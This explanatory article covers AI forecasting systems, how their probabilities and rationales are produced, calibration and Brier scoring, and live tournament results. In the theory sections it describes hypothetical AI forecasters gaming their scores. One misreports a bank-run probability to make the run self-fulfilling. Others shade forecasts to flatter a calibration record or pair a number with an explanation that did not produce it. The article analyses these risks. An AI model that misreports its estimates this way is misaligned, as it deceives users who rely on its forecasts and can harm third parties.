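# Can AI forecasters be trusted? Stated confidence, its checks, and the limits of explanations

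## How AI forecasters work and what it means to trust one

An AI forecaster is a computer system that estimates the probability of a future event using one or more large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. The user types in a question with a definite answer and a deadline, such as whether a named candidate will win an election. The system searches for news and data, then returns a number (the stated probability) and a written explanation (the rationale). Computers have long made forecasts in narrow fields such as the weather, using models that specialists fit to data on the thing they want to predict. An AI forecaster instead works from news reports and documents, much as a human analyst would, so the same system can take questions on almost any subject. It also gives its reasons in prose. Hindustan Times called this trait useful for persuading decision-makers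 in a report on the first AI victory in the Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting tournament, in September 2026.

Hürriyet Daily News reported that hedge funds are the quickest buyers of AI forecasting, and that the London startup Mantic also supplies a large American company with scenarios for how its sector might be regulated and has worked for the British government. In CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026), an investor on Mantic's board claims that some interested companies and government agencies have already integrated its system.

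Price explains part of the appeal of AI forecasters. A forecast from human superforecasters (people with a record of being among the most accurate) can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times. The company FutureSearch took five minutes and $8 to answer a question from Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* about whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It put the probability at 7%, citing 212 sources and giving four reasons: more than 200 viruses cause colds, the project to end them has a tight timetable, people may not bother with regular nasal sprays for a mild illness, and nobody measures colds well enough to verify a halving. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%, depending on how she read the wording.

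All four points support a low number, but none comes with a probability, and nothing in the text explains why the number is 7% rather than 3% or 12%.

### From the question to the number

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes one such system. In one example, President Trump had ordered in January 2025 that the Gulf of Mexico be renamed the "Gulf of America", and the system forecast whether the website WorldAtlas.com would display the new name before 1 July. It ran the question five times, starting from scratch each time with a probability of 50%. A run has up to ten steps. At each step, the language model picks an action, such as searching the web or opening a page, and writes down an updated probability, a confidence level, the evidence for and against, and the questions still open.

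In one of the five runs, the first search turned up the observation that attempts to rename places usually fail, and the probability fell to 5%. The model then opened a WorldAtlas page, took into account the executive order and a label change on Google Maps, and raised the probability to 65%. It stayed there through seven steps of inconclusive searching. On submission, the model lowered it to 28% without any new search result, explaining that static websites take one to three years to update. Murphy reads the drop as the model combining two concerns already in its material. That may be right, but the reading relies on the model's own text, and it would take experiments to show whether such text reflects what moved the number.

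The other four runs missed the point about static maps and ended at about 64% on average. The mean of all five was 57%, and the event did not happen. Because the 57% is an average, no run wrote a rationale for it. The run with the map argument wrote its rationale for a forecast half as large, and a rationale from any of the other runs would leave out the best argument the system found.

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a longer pipeline, developed at the hedge fund Bridgewater. Ten agents research the question independently. Another language model, the supervisor, then looks for disagreements in their reasoning traces (the text that a model writes before its answer) and runs searches to settle them. It produces a revised forecast and rates its confidence that the revision goes in the right direction. The revised forecast replaces the average of the ten agents'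 forecasts only if that rating is "high". If it is "medium" or "low", the system keeps the average, and the only text that weighs all ten runs against each other explains a forecast that the system discarded.

The last stage is a statistical correction that pushes probabilities away from 50%, because Alur and colleagues found that their models hedged. One of their examples asks, in July 2024, whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle record a month later. The model's text put the chance of the record surviving any given week above 99%, mentioned the Paris competition pool and the risk of a change on Wikipedia, and took off a percentage point for safety, from 98% to 97%. If the forecast before correction stood at 97%, the correction at its standard setting would turn it into 99.8%. The record did survive, so the correction would have improved the score. It would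 also have wiped out the very caution that the text explains. (The same setting would move Murphy's 57% to 62%, further from the right answer. The correction helps only when the original forecast is on the right side of 50%, as Alur and colleagues acknowledge.)

The probability can also differ from what the written rationale supports in less obvious ways. Murphy's system limits submitted probabilities to between 2% and 98%. If a run hits the step limit, the system can use the last recorded probability, which doesn't account for the final search result. Both systems can also receive the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on the event. Access to this price improved the AIA Forecaster's score by about 12% on questions from such markets. A rationale can therefore discuss the news while the probability it accompanies partly reflects other people's bets.

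Some designs combine a language model's judgement of the question with estimates produced in other ways. *CHAIN* (2026) describes one question on which the language model gave 60%, a separate calculation over 39 chains of cause and effect gave 99.999%, and a weighted combination of the two gave 84%.

These pipelines differ considerably, and their builders disagree about which stages help. The supervisor helped in tests by Alur and colleagues. When Murphy tried a related method in preliminary work, it did worse than plain averaging, and he found no clear overall gain from statistical correction with his main model. Unless a provider publishes its stages, a customer cannot tell which of them changed the forecast after the explanation was written.

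### Scoring the number

One outcome rarely shows whether a probability was good. Events with a true chance of 57% fail to happen 43% of the time, so a "No" doesn't prove that Murphy's 57% was a poor forecast. Scoring therefore requires many forecasts, and it measures two different qualities in them.

A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events it gives a 70% chance happen. An overconfident forecaster states probabilities further from 50% than the outcomes justify, and an underconfident one stays too close to 50%. Researchers usually summarize calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They group forecasts with similar probabilities, find the gap in each group between the average stated probability and the share of events that happened, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group.

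Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. It is usually measured by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), often written AUC. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen event that did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

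The Brier score depends on both qualities. It is the average of $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always states 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to each of ten events and six of them happen. The six contribute $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$ each and the other four contribute $0.8^2 = 0.64$ each, so the score is $(6 \times 0.04 + 4 \times 0.64)/10 = 0.28$. That is worse than stating 50% every time, even though most of the events did happen. Had the forecaster stated 60%, the score would have been $(6 \times 0.16 + 4 \times 0.36)/10 = 0.24$. The difference of 0.04 is the square of the calibration gap, $(0.8-0.6)^2$, and this holds generally. For a group of events that all receive the probability $p$ and of which a share $f$ happens,

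$$\text{Brier score} = f(1-p)^2 + (1-f)p^2 = (p-f)^2 + f(1-f).$$

The term $(p-f)^2$ is zero when the forecaster states the true frequency, so the Brier score rewards honest reporting (statisticians call such a score a proper scoring rule). The term $f(1-f)$ does not depend on $p$. It shrinks only if the forecaster can separate the more likely events in the group from the less likely ones, which takes discrimination.

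Three invented forecasters predict the same 100 events, of which 30 happen. The first always states 30%, the base rate, meaning the overall frequency of that kind of event. The second sorts the events into 60 unlikely ones, of which 6 happen, and 40 more likely ones, of which 24 happen, and states 10% for the unlikely ones and 60% for the others. The third sorts them the same way but exaggerates, stating 2% and 85%.

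| Forecaster | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 30% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Sorts, states 10% and 60% | 0 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Sorts, states 2% and 85% | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.18 |

The base-rate forecaster is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless, since it gives a customer no reason to prepare for one event rather than another. The exaggerating forecaster has a poor ECE but a better Brier score than the base-rate forecaster. A company that advertises good calibration has therefore told its customers little about skill, and a good Brier score does not guarantee that events forecast at 85% happen 85% of the time.

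Base rates are still hard to beat. On questions about data series such as share prices and economic statistics, Murphy found that base rates alone had a Brier score of about 0.174, compared with 0.139 for his own system (converted here from his index). Foresight-32B, a language model specially trained for forecasting, did not score statistically differently from the base rates on the questions it had answered.

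Correcting a model's probabilities afterwards can improve their calibration without changing their discrimination. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 for probabilities on 1,614 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Polymarket. A standard correction reduced ECE from 0.104 to 0.034 and the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.129. AUROC stayed at 0.723 because the correction adjusts all probabilities along a single curve that keeps them in the same order.

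The squared error also explains why forecasters average their runs. A system that flips between 0% and 100% at random has an expected score of 0.5, while the average of those two answers, 50%, scores 0.25. Real runs vary less than this. On a benchmark of 498 questions, Alur and colleagues report scores of 0.1182 for a single run, 0.1140 for the mean of ten, and 0.1076 for the complete system. On the same benchmark, the median forecast from a survey of the general public scored 0.1451, and the superforecasters' median scored 0.1110. Averaging separates the final number from any one run's text, but a provider that dropped it would lose some accuracy.

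### What one percentage can mean

People use a percentage for at least three kinds of statement, and the scores above apply to them differently.

A forecaster that puts 40% on a candidate winning is giving the probability of an event. Confidence in an answer is the chance that the forecaster's own answer is correct. CNA reported that Mantic gave Abelardo De La Espriella about a 40% chance of winning Colombia's presidential election when the consensus was near 30%, and he won. As a yes-or-no answer, that forecast is "no, he will not win" with 60% confidence, which was wrong even though the forecast was closer to the outcome than the consensus. If the question had been "who will win?", the same 40% could have been Mantic's confidence in naming him as the most likely of several candidates.

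Dai and colleagues also point out that a perfect system should be 100% confident in its answer to a mathematics problem but should still assign a 50% chance to a fair coin landing heads. Doubt about the mathematics reflects something the system lacks, which a better model can fix, whereas a probability near 50% may be the best forecast anyone can make.

A forecaster can also be uncertain about the probability itself. Someone who has tossed a coin thousands of times and someone who has never heard of either team in a match may both say 50%. The coin-tosser would hardly change that figure after one more toss, while the other person should change it a lot on learning that one team's best player is injured. Statisticians often describe this uncertainty with a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible values of the probability. Its two parameters work roughly like counts of earlier cases that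 ended in "yes" and in "no". Dai and colleagues compare Beta(30, 20) with Beta(3, 2). Both have a mean of 60%, but the standard deviation is about 7 percentage points for the first and 20 for the second. Five more comparable cases, all ending in "no", would lower the first estimate, which rests on more evidence, to about 55% and the second to 30%.

Somebody deciding whether to pay for more research most needs to know how well-founded a forecast is. Outcomes reveal little about this, because each event happens or fails to happen only once, and a well-founded 60% gets the same Brier score as a flimsy 60%. Dai and colleagues therefore trained a small model on the spread of human forecasts as well as on outcomes. The uncertainty it produced was larger where forecasts were more badly wrong, while the confidence that language models reported when asked was a noisy guide to their errors. One weakness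 of the method is that the spread reflects disagreement between people on Metaculus but how much the price moved over time on Polymarket.

The WorldAtlas runs averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. A reader who saw only the average could not have known how shaky it was. A system's "confidence" can also be separate from its probability. Murphy's system records low, medium or high confidence next to the probability. The AIA Forecaster uses the same three words to rate whether the supervisor's revision goes in the right direction, so a forecast of 50% can still come with "high" confidence.

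### Three meanings of trust

Someone who trusts an AI forecaster may be relying on its accuracy, its honesty about uncertainty, or the faithfulness of its explanations. An accurate forecaster gives probabilities close to what happens and distinguishes likely events from unlikely ones. If it is honest about uncertainty, events it gives an 80% chance should happen about 80% of the time, and it should be clear when a forecast is a guess. A faithful explanation reflects what actually determined the forecast.

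A system can easily give calibrated probabilities without distinguishing between similar events or explaining its forecasts accurately. For example, a system could publish the base rate as its forecast, then have a language model write two paragraphs about this week's news to accompany it. Its probabilities would be calibrated, but it would give every event of the same kind the same probability. Its explanation would also be false, since the news had no influence on the number. A customer who checked only the calibration record would miss both problems.

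Which property matters depends on how the forecast is used. A fund that places hundreds of small bets needs accuracy, and it needs calibration to decide how much to stake, but it doesn't need the written rationale. An official with one decision to make, by contrast, may have information that the system lacks. Suppose she has heard that WorldAtlas is about to redraw its maps. If the forecast was low because the maps had not been changing, she should raise it considerably. If the rationale mentioned the maps but they played no part in the number, raising it for that reason would be a mistake. Only a faithful explanation lets her tell these cases apart.

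There is some evidence that a forecaster's written reasoning adds little information beyond its probability. When Dai and colleagues gave their correcting model the reasoning as well as the probability, AUROC rose from 0.744 to 0.745 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.679 to 0.682 for a Llama model. But the correcting model was very small by current standards, with a billion parameters, so it may have missed information that a more capable reader would find in the same text.

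Designers can also try to make the forecast follow from the explanation. *LEAP* (2026) has a language model judge each piece of evidence separately, then combines the judgements with an explicit probabilistic model, so that an auditor can inspect the final step. Murphy tested a similar method. A model rated from 0 to 10 how typical each search result would look if the event were going to happen, and again if it were not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then turned the ratings into a forecast. On 80 questions, the best version had a Brier score of about 0.117, worse than the 0.088 of his ordinary system, in which the language model writes down a new probability at each step. He had tuned the formula on those same questions, which should have improved its score. One experiment of this size cannot show that making a forecaster easier to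 inspect always reduces accuracy, but the more open method was less accurate in this case. Even then, an auditor could inspect only the arithmetic, because the ratings still came from a language model, with no more guarantee than before of what had produced them.

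## Theory: what a calibration record can and cannot prove

The formula that splits a group's Brier score into two terms also proves that the score rewards a forecaster for reporting the probability it actually holds. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability $q$ but reports $p$. With $q$ in place of the share of events that happen, the formula gives the score it expects:

$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

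The honest report, $p=q$, is therefore the single best one, and a report that is off by $d$ worsens the expected score by $d^2$. A forecaster that believes 70% but reports 90% has an expected score of 0.25 instead of 0.21.

Some sensible-looking scores lack this property. If the penalty were the distance between the report $p$ and the outcome, a forecaster with a belief of 70% would expect to lose $0.7(1-p) + 0.3p = 0.7 - 0.4p$. This loss is smallest at $p = 1$, so the forecaster's best report would be 100%.

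The proof assumes that the forecaster chooses its forecast only to maximize its expected score and that the forecast does not affect the event, but both assumptions can fail in practice. McCarthy stated the second assumption in 1956, and most work on scoring rules has kept it, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025).

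### Contests that reward only the winner

Forecasting contests usually give the prize to whoever ranks first, so entrants want the best chance of winning, which is not the same as the best expected score. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one event and two forecasters, who believe its probability is 80% and 90%. If both are honest, the forecaster who says 80% wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she says 95% instead, she wins if it happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance. The exaggeration worsens her expected Brier score by only $0.15^2 = 0.0225$.

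People do this in real contests. In 2017, Andrew Landgraf won a contest on the data science site Kaggle to predict the results of an American college basketball tournament. He told Kaggle that he had modelled his competitors' likely submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

This can matter for a language model even if only its developer wants to win. The developer decides how far to push the system's probabilities away from 50%, and one who wants first place has a reason to push them further than past outcomes justify.

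Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can always make honesty strictly the best strategy. They propose a lottery instead, in which a better score gives a forecaster a better chance of winning. With two forecasters and one event, each forecaster's chance is 50% plus half the amount by which their Brier score beats the rival's. The forecaster who believes 80% now expects to win 50.5% of the time if she says so, and 49.4% if she says 95%. However, a single lottery hardly favours the better forecaster. With many independent events, the organizer can hold one lottery per event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance of winning the prize then approaches 100% as the number of events grows.

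### Forecasts that change the outcome

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study forecasts that influence the event they are about. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability $p$ of a run on a bank, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing it. The actual probability of a run becomes

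$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% each make themselves true. Each is honest, since the AI believes the number once it has published it, and each would be perfectly calibrated over many such banks. Their expected Brier scores are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. But the formula also implies that announcing a run as certain would make it 94.6% likely, for a better expected score of 0.054. An AI that optimized only its score would therefore report a number it doesn't believe and set off a run on a bank that would probably have avoided one after an honest forecast of 10%. Its calibration record would still look decent, with a gap of about five percentage points between its forecasts and how often runs occurred.

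The trouble can arise even when only one forecast makes itself true. Suppose that forecast is 20%, and that every ten points added to a forecast raise the probability of the event by two points. Reporting 20% gives an expected score of 0.16, where lower is better. Reporting 10% lowers the actual probability to 18% and the expected score to 0.154. In this example, the forecaster loses less by misreporting the probability than they gain by making the outcome more certain and so easier to predict.

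Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such cases exist for every strictly proper scoring rule (one under which only an honest report has the best expected score when forecasts have no influence). Under fairly mild conditions on how forecasts influence outcomes, an honest report almost never has the best expected score. For the Brier score and yes-or-no questions, they also show that the gap between the report and the actual probability cannot exceed the strength of the influence times the report's distance from 50%. In the example, that limit is 0.2 × 40 = 8 percentage points, exactly the gap between 10% and 18%. Gaps of more than 5 to 10 points were common in their simulations, but the simulated forecasts had a lot of influence, so this is weak evidence about ordinary questions.

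They also show that, for yes-or-no questions, some scoring rules make the gap as small as one likes. But these rules must penalize mistakes at some probabilities vastly more than equal mistakes at others, which makes them impractical. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can do this in general. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, reaches a similar conclusion about ordinary scoring rules and constructs a simple class of rules that, in a model with audits, removes the incentive to manipulate.

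Another remedy is to repeatedly move the forecast to the probability that the last forecast produced, without rewarding the system for its effect on the event. This leads to a self-fulfilling forecast, but the starting point determines which one. In the bank example, a system that starts at 50% drifts down to 10%, while one that starts at 70% drifts up to 90%. Both systems end up honest and calibrated, but the bank is likely to survive under only one of them.

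Most forecasts that AI systems are asked for today probably have little influence on the outcome. WorldAtlas, for example, is unlikely to change its maps because a language model gave a probability of 57%. But when a forecast does influence the outcome, it can also damage a good forecaster's record. If a ministry prevents an attack because a system gave it an 80% probability, the forecast counts against the system.

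### Honest reports and calibrated ones

A forecaster can honestly report its beliefs and still be badly calibrated, for example if it believes there is a 90% chance of events that happen 70% of the time.

Conversely, published forecasts can be calibrated even when the system misreports its estimates. Suppose a system writes 90% whenever it estimates 70%, because its users like confident answers. Its provider notices that events forecast at 90% happen 70% of the time, and publishes 70% instead. A calibration record can therefore show that the published forecasts are accurate on average, but not that the system reported its own estimates. For a language model, it isn't even obvious that there is a belief behind the number it writes, though Oesterheld and colleagues assume there is.

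*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, a 1982 paper by the statistician A. P. Dawid, considers a weather forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day, knowing the weather so far, and whose probabilities obey the laws of probability. Someone selects an unlimited number of days using any rule that can be applied before the day's outcome is known, such as "all days with a forecast near 30%" or "all days after rain". Dawid proved that the forecaster must be certain that, on those days, the average forecast and the share of rainy days will converge. This is because the forecaster expects each day's error to be zero on average, given everything known beforehand, so the errors cancel out in the long run.

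This certainty concerns only what the forecaster expects, and the actual weather may differ. Dawid found that troubling, because a consistent forecaster has to rule out its own miscalibration completely, however much evidence of it accumulates. Strictly speaking, someone who corrects their probabilities after seeing a bad record is being inconsistent, but Dawid thought people should do it anyway. He saw no dilemma for a statistical system that someone has built, because nobody regarded it as infallible and its owners can modify or discard it once its predictions don't match what happens. AI forecasters are such systems, so their developers need no further justification for correcting them.

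Dawid's theorem implies that if stated probabilities keep differing from observed frequencies over a long series, something is wrong with the model behind the forecasts. A good record proves much less because, as Dawid noted, a forecaster who stated the base rate every day would have one too.

### Passing the test without knowing anything

Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) showed that a forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing even the base rate. A forecaster with no knowledge of the weather can guarantee good calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does, if it picks its forecasts partly at random.

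A forecaster needs randomness to guarantee calibration. Oakes (1985) showed that for any fixed forecasting rule there is a pattern of weather on which the rule is miscalibrated. For example, if it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%, it rains after every low forecast and never after a high one. A forecaster who tosses a coin to decide between 49% and 51% avoids this problem, because the weather is settled before the coin lands and so can't depend on the result.

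The short proof in Foster and Vohra's survey *Calibration* (2011) treats forecasting as a game in which the forecaster tries to keep the calibration error low and Nature tries to make it high. If Nature announces its plan in advance, the forecaster can work out the probability of rain each day, even if the plan involves chance, and report it rounded to a fixed grid such as whole percentages. This keeps the calibration error small. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, in a finite game where one side's gain is the other's loss and both may randomize, the forecaster can do just as well without seeing Nature's plan. So some randomized strategy keeps the error small against every possible sequence of weather. Hart's *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022) shows that $N^3$ forecasts are enough to guarantee a calibration error of at most $1/N$, so 1,000 forecasts are enough for an error of at most ten percentage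 points, and 8,000 for at most five.

These numbers are large for a forecasting company, but they come from a guarantee that holds even against an opponent who chooses outcomes to make the forecasts look miscalibrated. Ordinary events aren't chosen that way, so a forecaster without skill can usually get a good calibration record much sooner by predicting base rates.

Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, argue that the Brier score tests expertise better than calibration does, because a forecaster can always make its calibration error small. They illustrate the difference with weather that alternates between rain and sun. The table adds one more forecast, adapted from Foster and Vohra's survey.

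| Forecast when it rains every other day | Calibration part | Remainder | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% before rain, 0% before sun | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% before rain, 10% before sun | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

A forecaster who says 90% for some events and 10% for others can have a calibration error and still get a far better Brier score than one who always says 50%. Foster and Hart give a simple procedure for removing another forecaster's calibration error as outcomes come in, while keeping that forecaster's ability to separate likely events from unlikely ones.

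Calibration measures can give honest forecasts worse scores than dishonest ones. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) considers events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. If an honest forecaster reports each probability exactly, no two forecasts are the same, so each forms its own group. The forecaster's expected calibration error (ECE) is then the average distance between forecast and outcome, about 0.48. Someone who always says 50% would have an ECE of about 0.04 over 100 such events. Grouping similar forecasts makes the difference much smaller, but the paper finds that stating the base rate never does worse than honesty on any previously known calibration measure.

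Forecasters can also improve a calibration record by misreporting on purpose, as *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) points out. Suppose nine of the ten events a forecaster put at 70% have happened. It can bring the share that happens closer to 70% by also assigning 70% to a few events it thinks have a 40% chance. Under one measure that *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) examines, an honest forecaster's total error can grow with the square root of the number of forecasts, while a strategic forecaster's grows far more slowly.

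Dawid's theorem suggests catching some of this by checking calibration on many different selections of forecasts. Foster and Vohra give the example of two dry days followed by two wet ones, over and over, with a forecast of a 50% chance of rain every day. The forecast is calibrated across all days, and also on odd days alone and even days alone. It is not calibrated on days that follow two dry ones, because it always rains then.

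But adding selections doesn't solve the problem in principle. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved in 2003 that an ignorant forecaster can eventually pass even an infinite list of such checks, including every one a computer program could carry out. The same year, Sandroni proved a broader result for tests that end after a fixed number of forecasts. If such a test almost always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, an ignorant forecaster who knows the test can pass it just as reliably. Keeping the test secret doesn't help much, because the forecaster can prepare for a random mixture of possible tests.

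These theorems show that a passing strategy exists, but it may be too hard to compute. Fortnow and Vohra designed a quick test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by factoring large numbers, and much of modern cryptography relies on the assumption that this is infeasible.

Another approach is to compare several forecasters on the same events. Feinberg and Stewart proposed checking each forecaster's calibration given what the others said, for instance by counting how many events happened when one forecaster said 70% and another said 40%. Al-Najjar and Weinstein showed that if one of two experts is informed, a comparison can identify which one within a fixed time, and it doesn't require knowing the true probabilities beforehand. But Olszewski and Sandroni found that if neither expert knows the truth, both may still pass a test of this kind.

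In practice, this favours comparing Brier scores on the same questions and including base-rate forecasts in the comparison. A system that wins has information that the other forecasters lack or use less well. That information may come from others, since a system can also score well by copying market prices.

### Errors that cancel out

Suppose a system gives a 70% probability to each of 100 questions about elections and 100 about the economy. The predicted event happens for 85 of the election questions and 55 of the economic ones. That is 140 of 200, or exactly 70%, so the record looks perfect. Yet the system's forecasts are 15 percentage points too low on elections and 15 too high on the economy. Stating 85% and 55% would have improved its Brier score from 0.21 to 0.1875. A standard correction cannot make this improvement, because it adjusts every 70% forecast in the same way, and 70% is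 already right on average.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced a stricter standard called multicalibration, which requires a predictor to be calibrated on many subgroups at once. The groups may overlap, so a question about an election in Brazil could belong to three groups: elections, South America and deadlines within a month. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) reports the ECE of the worst group alongside the overall ECE. Large errors in a small group have little effect on the overall ECE. If 20 forecasts out of 1,000 are too high by 30 percentage points, they add at most 0.006 to the overall ECE, while the ECE of that group is 0.30.

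Anyone who looks for the worst-calibrated group can mistake luck for poor calibration. If 20 groups each contain 25 forecasts at 70%, and all are perfectly calibrated in the long run, there is still roughly an 80% chance that at least one group will be off by 18 points or more through luck alone. Whoever runs the check should therefore choose the groups before seeing the outcomes, and treat the worst result as a reason to collect more data on that group.

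Errors can cancel in the same way within the ECE's bins, which are groups of similar forecasts. For example, a forecaster might make 100 forecasts of 62%, of which 72 come true, and 100 forecasts of 72%, of which 62 come true. With one bin from 60% to 80%, the average forecast and the share of events that happen are both 67%, so the ECE is zero. Splitting that bin at 70% raises the ECE to 0.10.

Wide bins can hide errors. Researchers commonly use 15 bins of equal width, and *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) found that this sometimes underestimated the error because most of a model's predictions fell into one or two bins. Narrow bins can overstate the error because each holds few forecasts, so luck looks like miscalibration. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes 100 forecasts close to 50%, the expected calibration error (ECE) averages about 0.12 with ten bins of ten.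 With 1,000 forecasts in ten bins of 100, it falls to about 0.04.

*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the number of bins giving the least biased estimate grew with the number of forecasts. In *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, Futami and Fujisawa (2024) derive the best number of bins from theory, for bins of equal width and for bins with equal numbers of forecasts. *V-ECE* (2026) replaces bins with a classifier trained to estimate how often events happen at each stated probability. Even with these methods, two companies' ECEs are comparable only if both companies publish their forecasts or at least use the same bins on similar numbers of questions.

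### How many forecasts it takes

Suppose events that a system puts at 90% really happen 80% of the time. The number of forecasts needed to notice depends on two choices: how often the test may raise a false alarm when the system is calibrated (the significance level, usually 5%), and how often it should detect the error when there is one (the power, usually 80%). With a stated probability $p_0$ and a true frequency $p_1$, the standard approximation is

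$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2.$$

In the normal distribution, 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% test and 0.84 to 80% power. *Sample sizes required*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the American standards institute, derives this kind of formula for checking the share of defective products, which is the same problem. For a test of 90% against 80%, the numerator before squaring is $1.96 \times 0.3 + 0.84 \times 0.4 \approx 0.925$. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives 85.5, so the test needs 86 forecasts.

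| Stated probability | True frequency | Forecasts needed at that probability |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 86 |
| 70% | 60% | 172 |
| 75% | 70% | 610 |
| 1% | 2% | 979 |

The formula approximates the exact binomial distribution with a normal curve, which NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator* warns is unreliable for extreme probabilities or small samples. Its rule of thumb is that the sample should be large enough to give more than about five expected events and five expected non-events if the forecaster is calibrated. The first row meets this condition with 8.6 expected non-events, and the last row meets it with 9.8 expected events. Exact binomial calculations put the power in those two rows at 76 to 77% instead of 80%, so reaching 80% requires slightly larger samples.

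Checking a forecaster's calibration at a given probability requires many forecasts made at about that probability. A record of 500 questions spread evenly over ten probability levels has only 50 at each level. That is too few to reliably tell whether events happen 90% or 80% of the time, and splitting the questions by topic leaves even fewer.

The forecasts also have to be independent. Forecasts on five questions about the same election may all go wrong together, so they provide less evidence than five independent forecasts. If the outcomes within each group of five have a correlation of 0.5, a standard adjustment multiplies the required number of forecasts by $1 + 4 \times 0.5 = 3$, from 86 to 258.

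Forecasts of rare events are the hardest to check. Among 979 forecasts of 1%, about ten events should occur if the forecasts are calibrated and about twenty if the true risk is 2%, so only about ten events separate the two cases. The error also barely changes the Brier score, since stating 1% instead of 2% raises the expected score by only $0.01^2 = 0.0001$ per forecast. Yet an insurer that relied on the 1% would, on average, pay out twice what it had budgeted for.

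## Live tournaments: forecasts scored after the event

Hundreds of forecasts help to judge a forecaster only if nobody could have fitted them to the outcomes. In a live tournament, the organizer collects every forecast before the event and scores them all afterwards. Because the event hasn't happened yet, a language model can't have learned the outcome in training and a search engine can't return an article about it. Developers also can't quietly drop the questions their system got wrong, or keep adjusting the system until it gets them right. A test on past events may have any of these problems. This is why Metaculus, in a synthesis of eleven of its own analyses, does not treat claims of superforecaster-level accuracy on past questions as conclusive.

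Live evidence has drawbacks too. It comes late. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyzes the Metaculus tournament that ran from January to April 2026, but it appeared in September, when the systems it describes were already several months old. Most live questions also resolve within months, and a forecaster can still look up what other people predict.

### Bots against professionals

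Since 2024, Metaculus has run a series of tournaments, now called FutureEval, that compare AI forecasters ("bots") with ten Pro Forecasters, whom it selects for their track record and for explaining their forecasts clearly. In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus released 348 questions to the bots one at a time and closed each after two hours. The Pros answered a random sample of about a hundred of these questions and had two days for each. They could see and discuss each other's forecasts, which were hidden from the bots.

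To form a bot team, Metaculus ranked the bots on the questions that the Pros had not answered and took the top ten. Had it picked the team on the shared questions, it would have favoured bots that were merely lucky there. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts, and the bot team's score is

$$100 \times \ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{Pros}}},$$

where each $p$ is the probability that the team gave to what actually happened. If the bots say 57%, the Pros say 70% and the event happens, the bots score about −20. Like the Brier score, this logarithmic score rewards honest reporting, but it sets no limit on the penalty for a confident mistake. If the bots say 1%, the Pros say 10% and the event happens, the bots lose 230 points. Over 99 questions, that one miss would lower their average by 2.3.

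| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 (derived from the p-value) |

The Pros came out ahead all six times, but their lead was statistically significant only in Q3 2024, Q1 2025 and Q2 2025. The latest result is from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

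A lead that isn't statistically significant can mean that the two sides are close or that the test was too weak to separate them. The spring 2026 interval is narrow enough to suggest that they were close. Even at its lower end, the bots would have assigned about 67% where the Pros assigned 70%. The summer result is weaker evidence of closeness than its tiny gap suggests, because Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about three points. Either side could still have a moderate lead.

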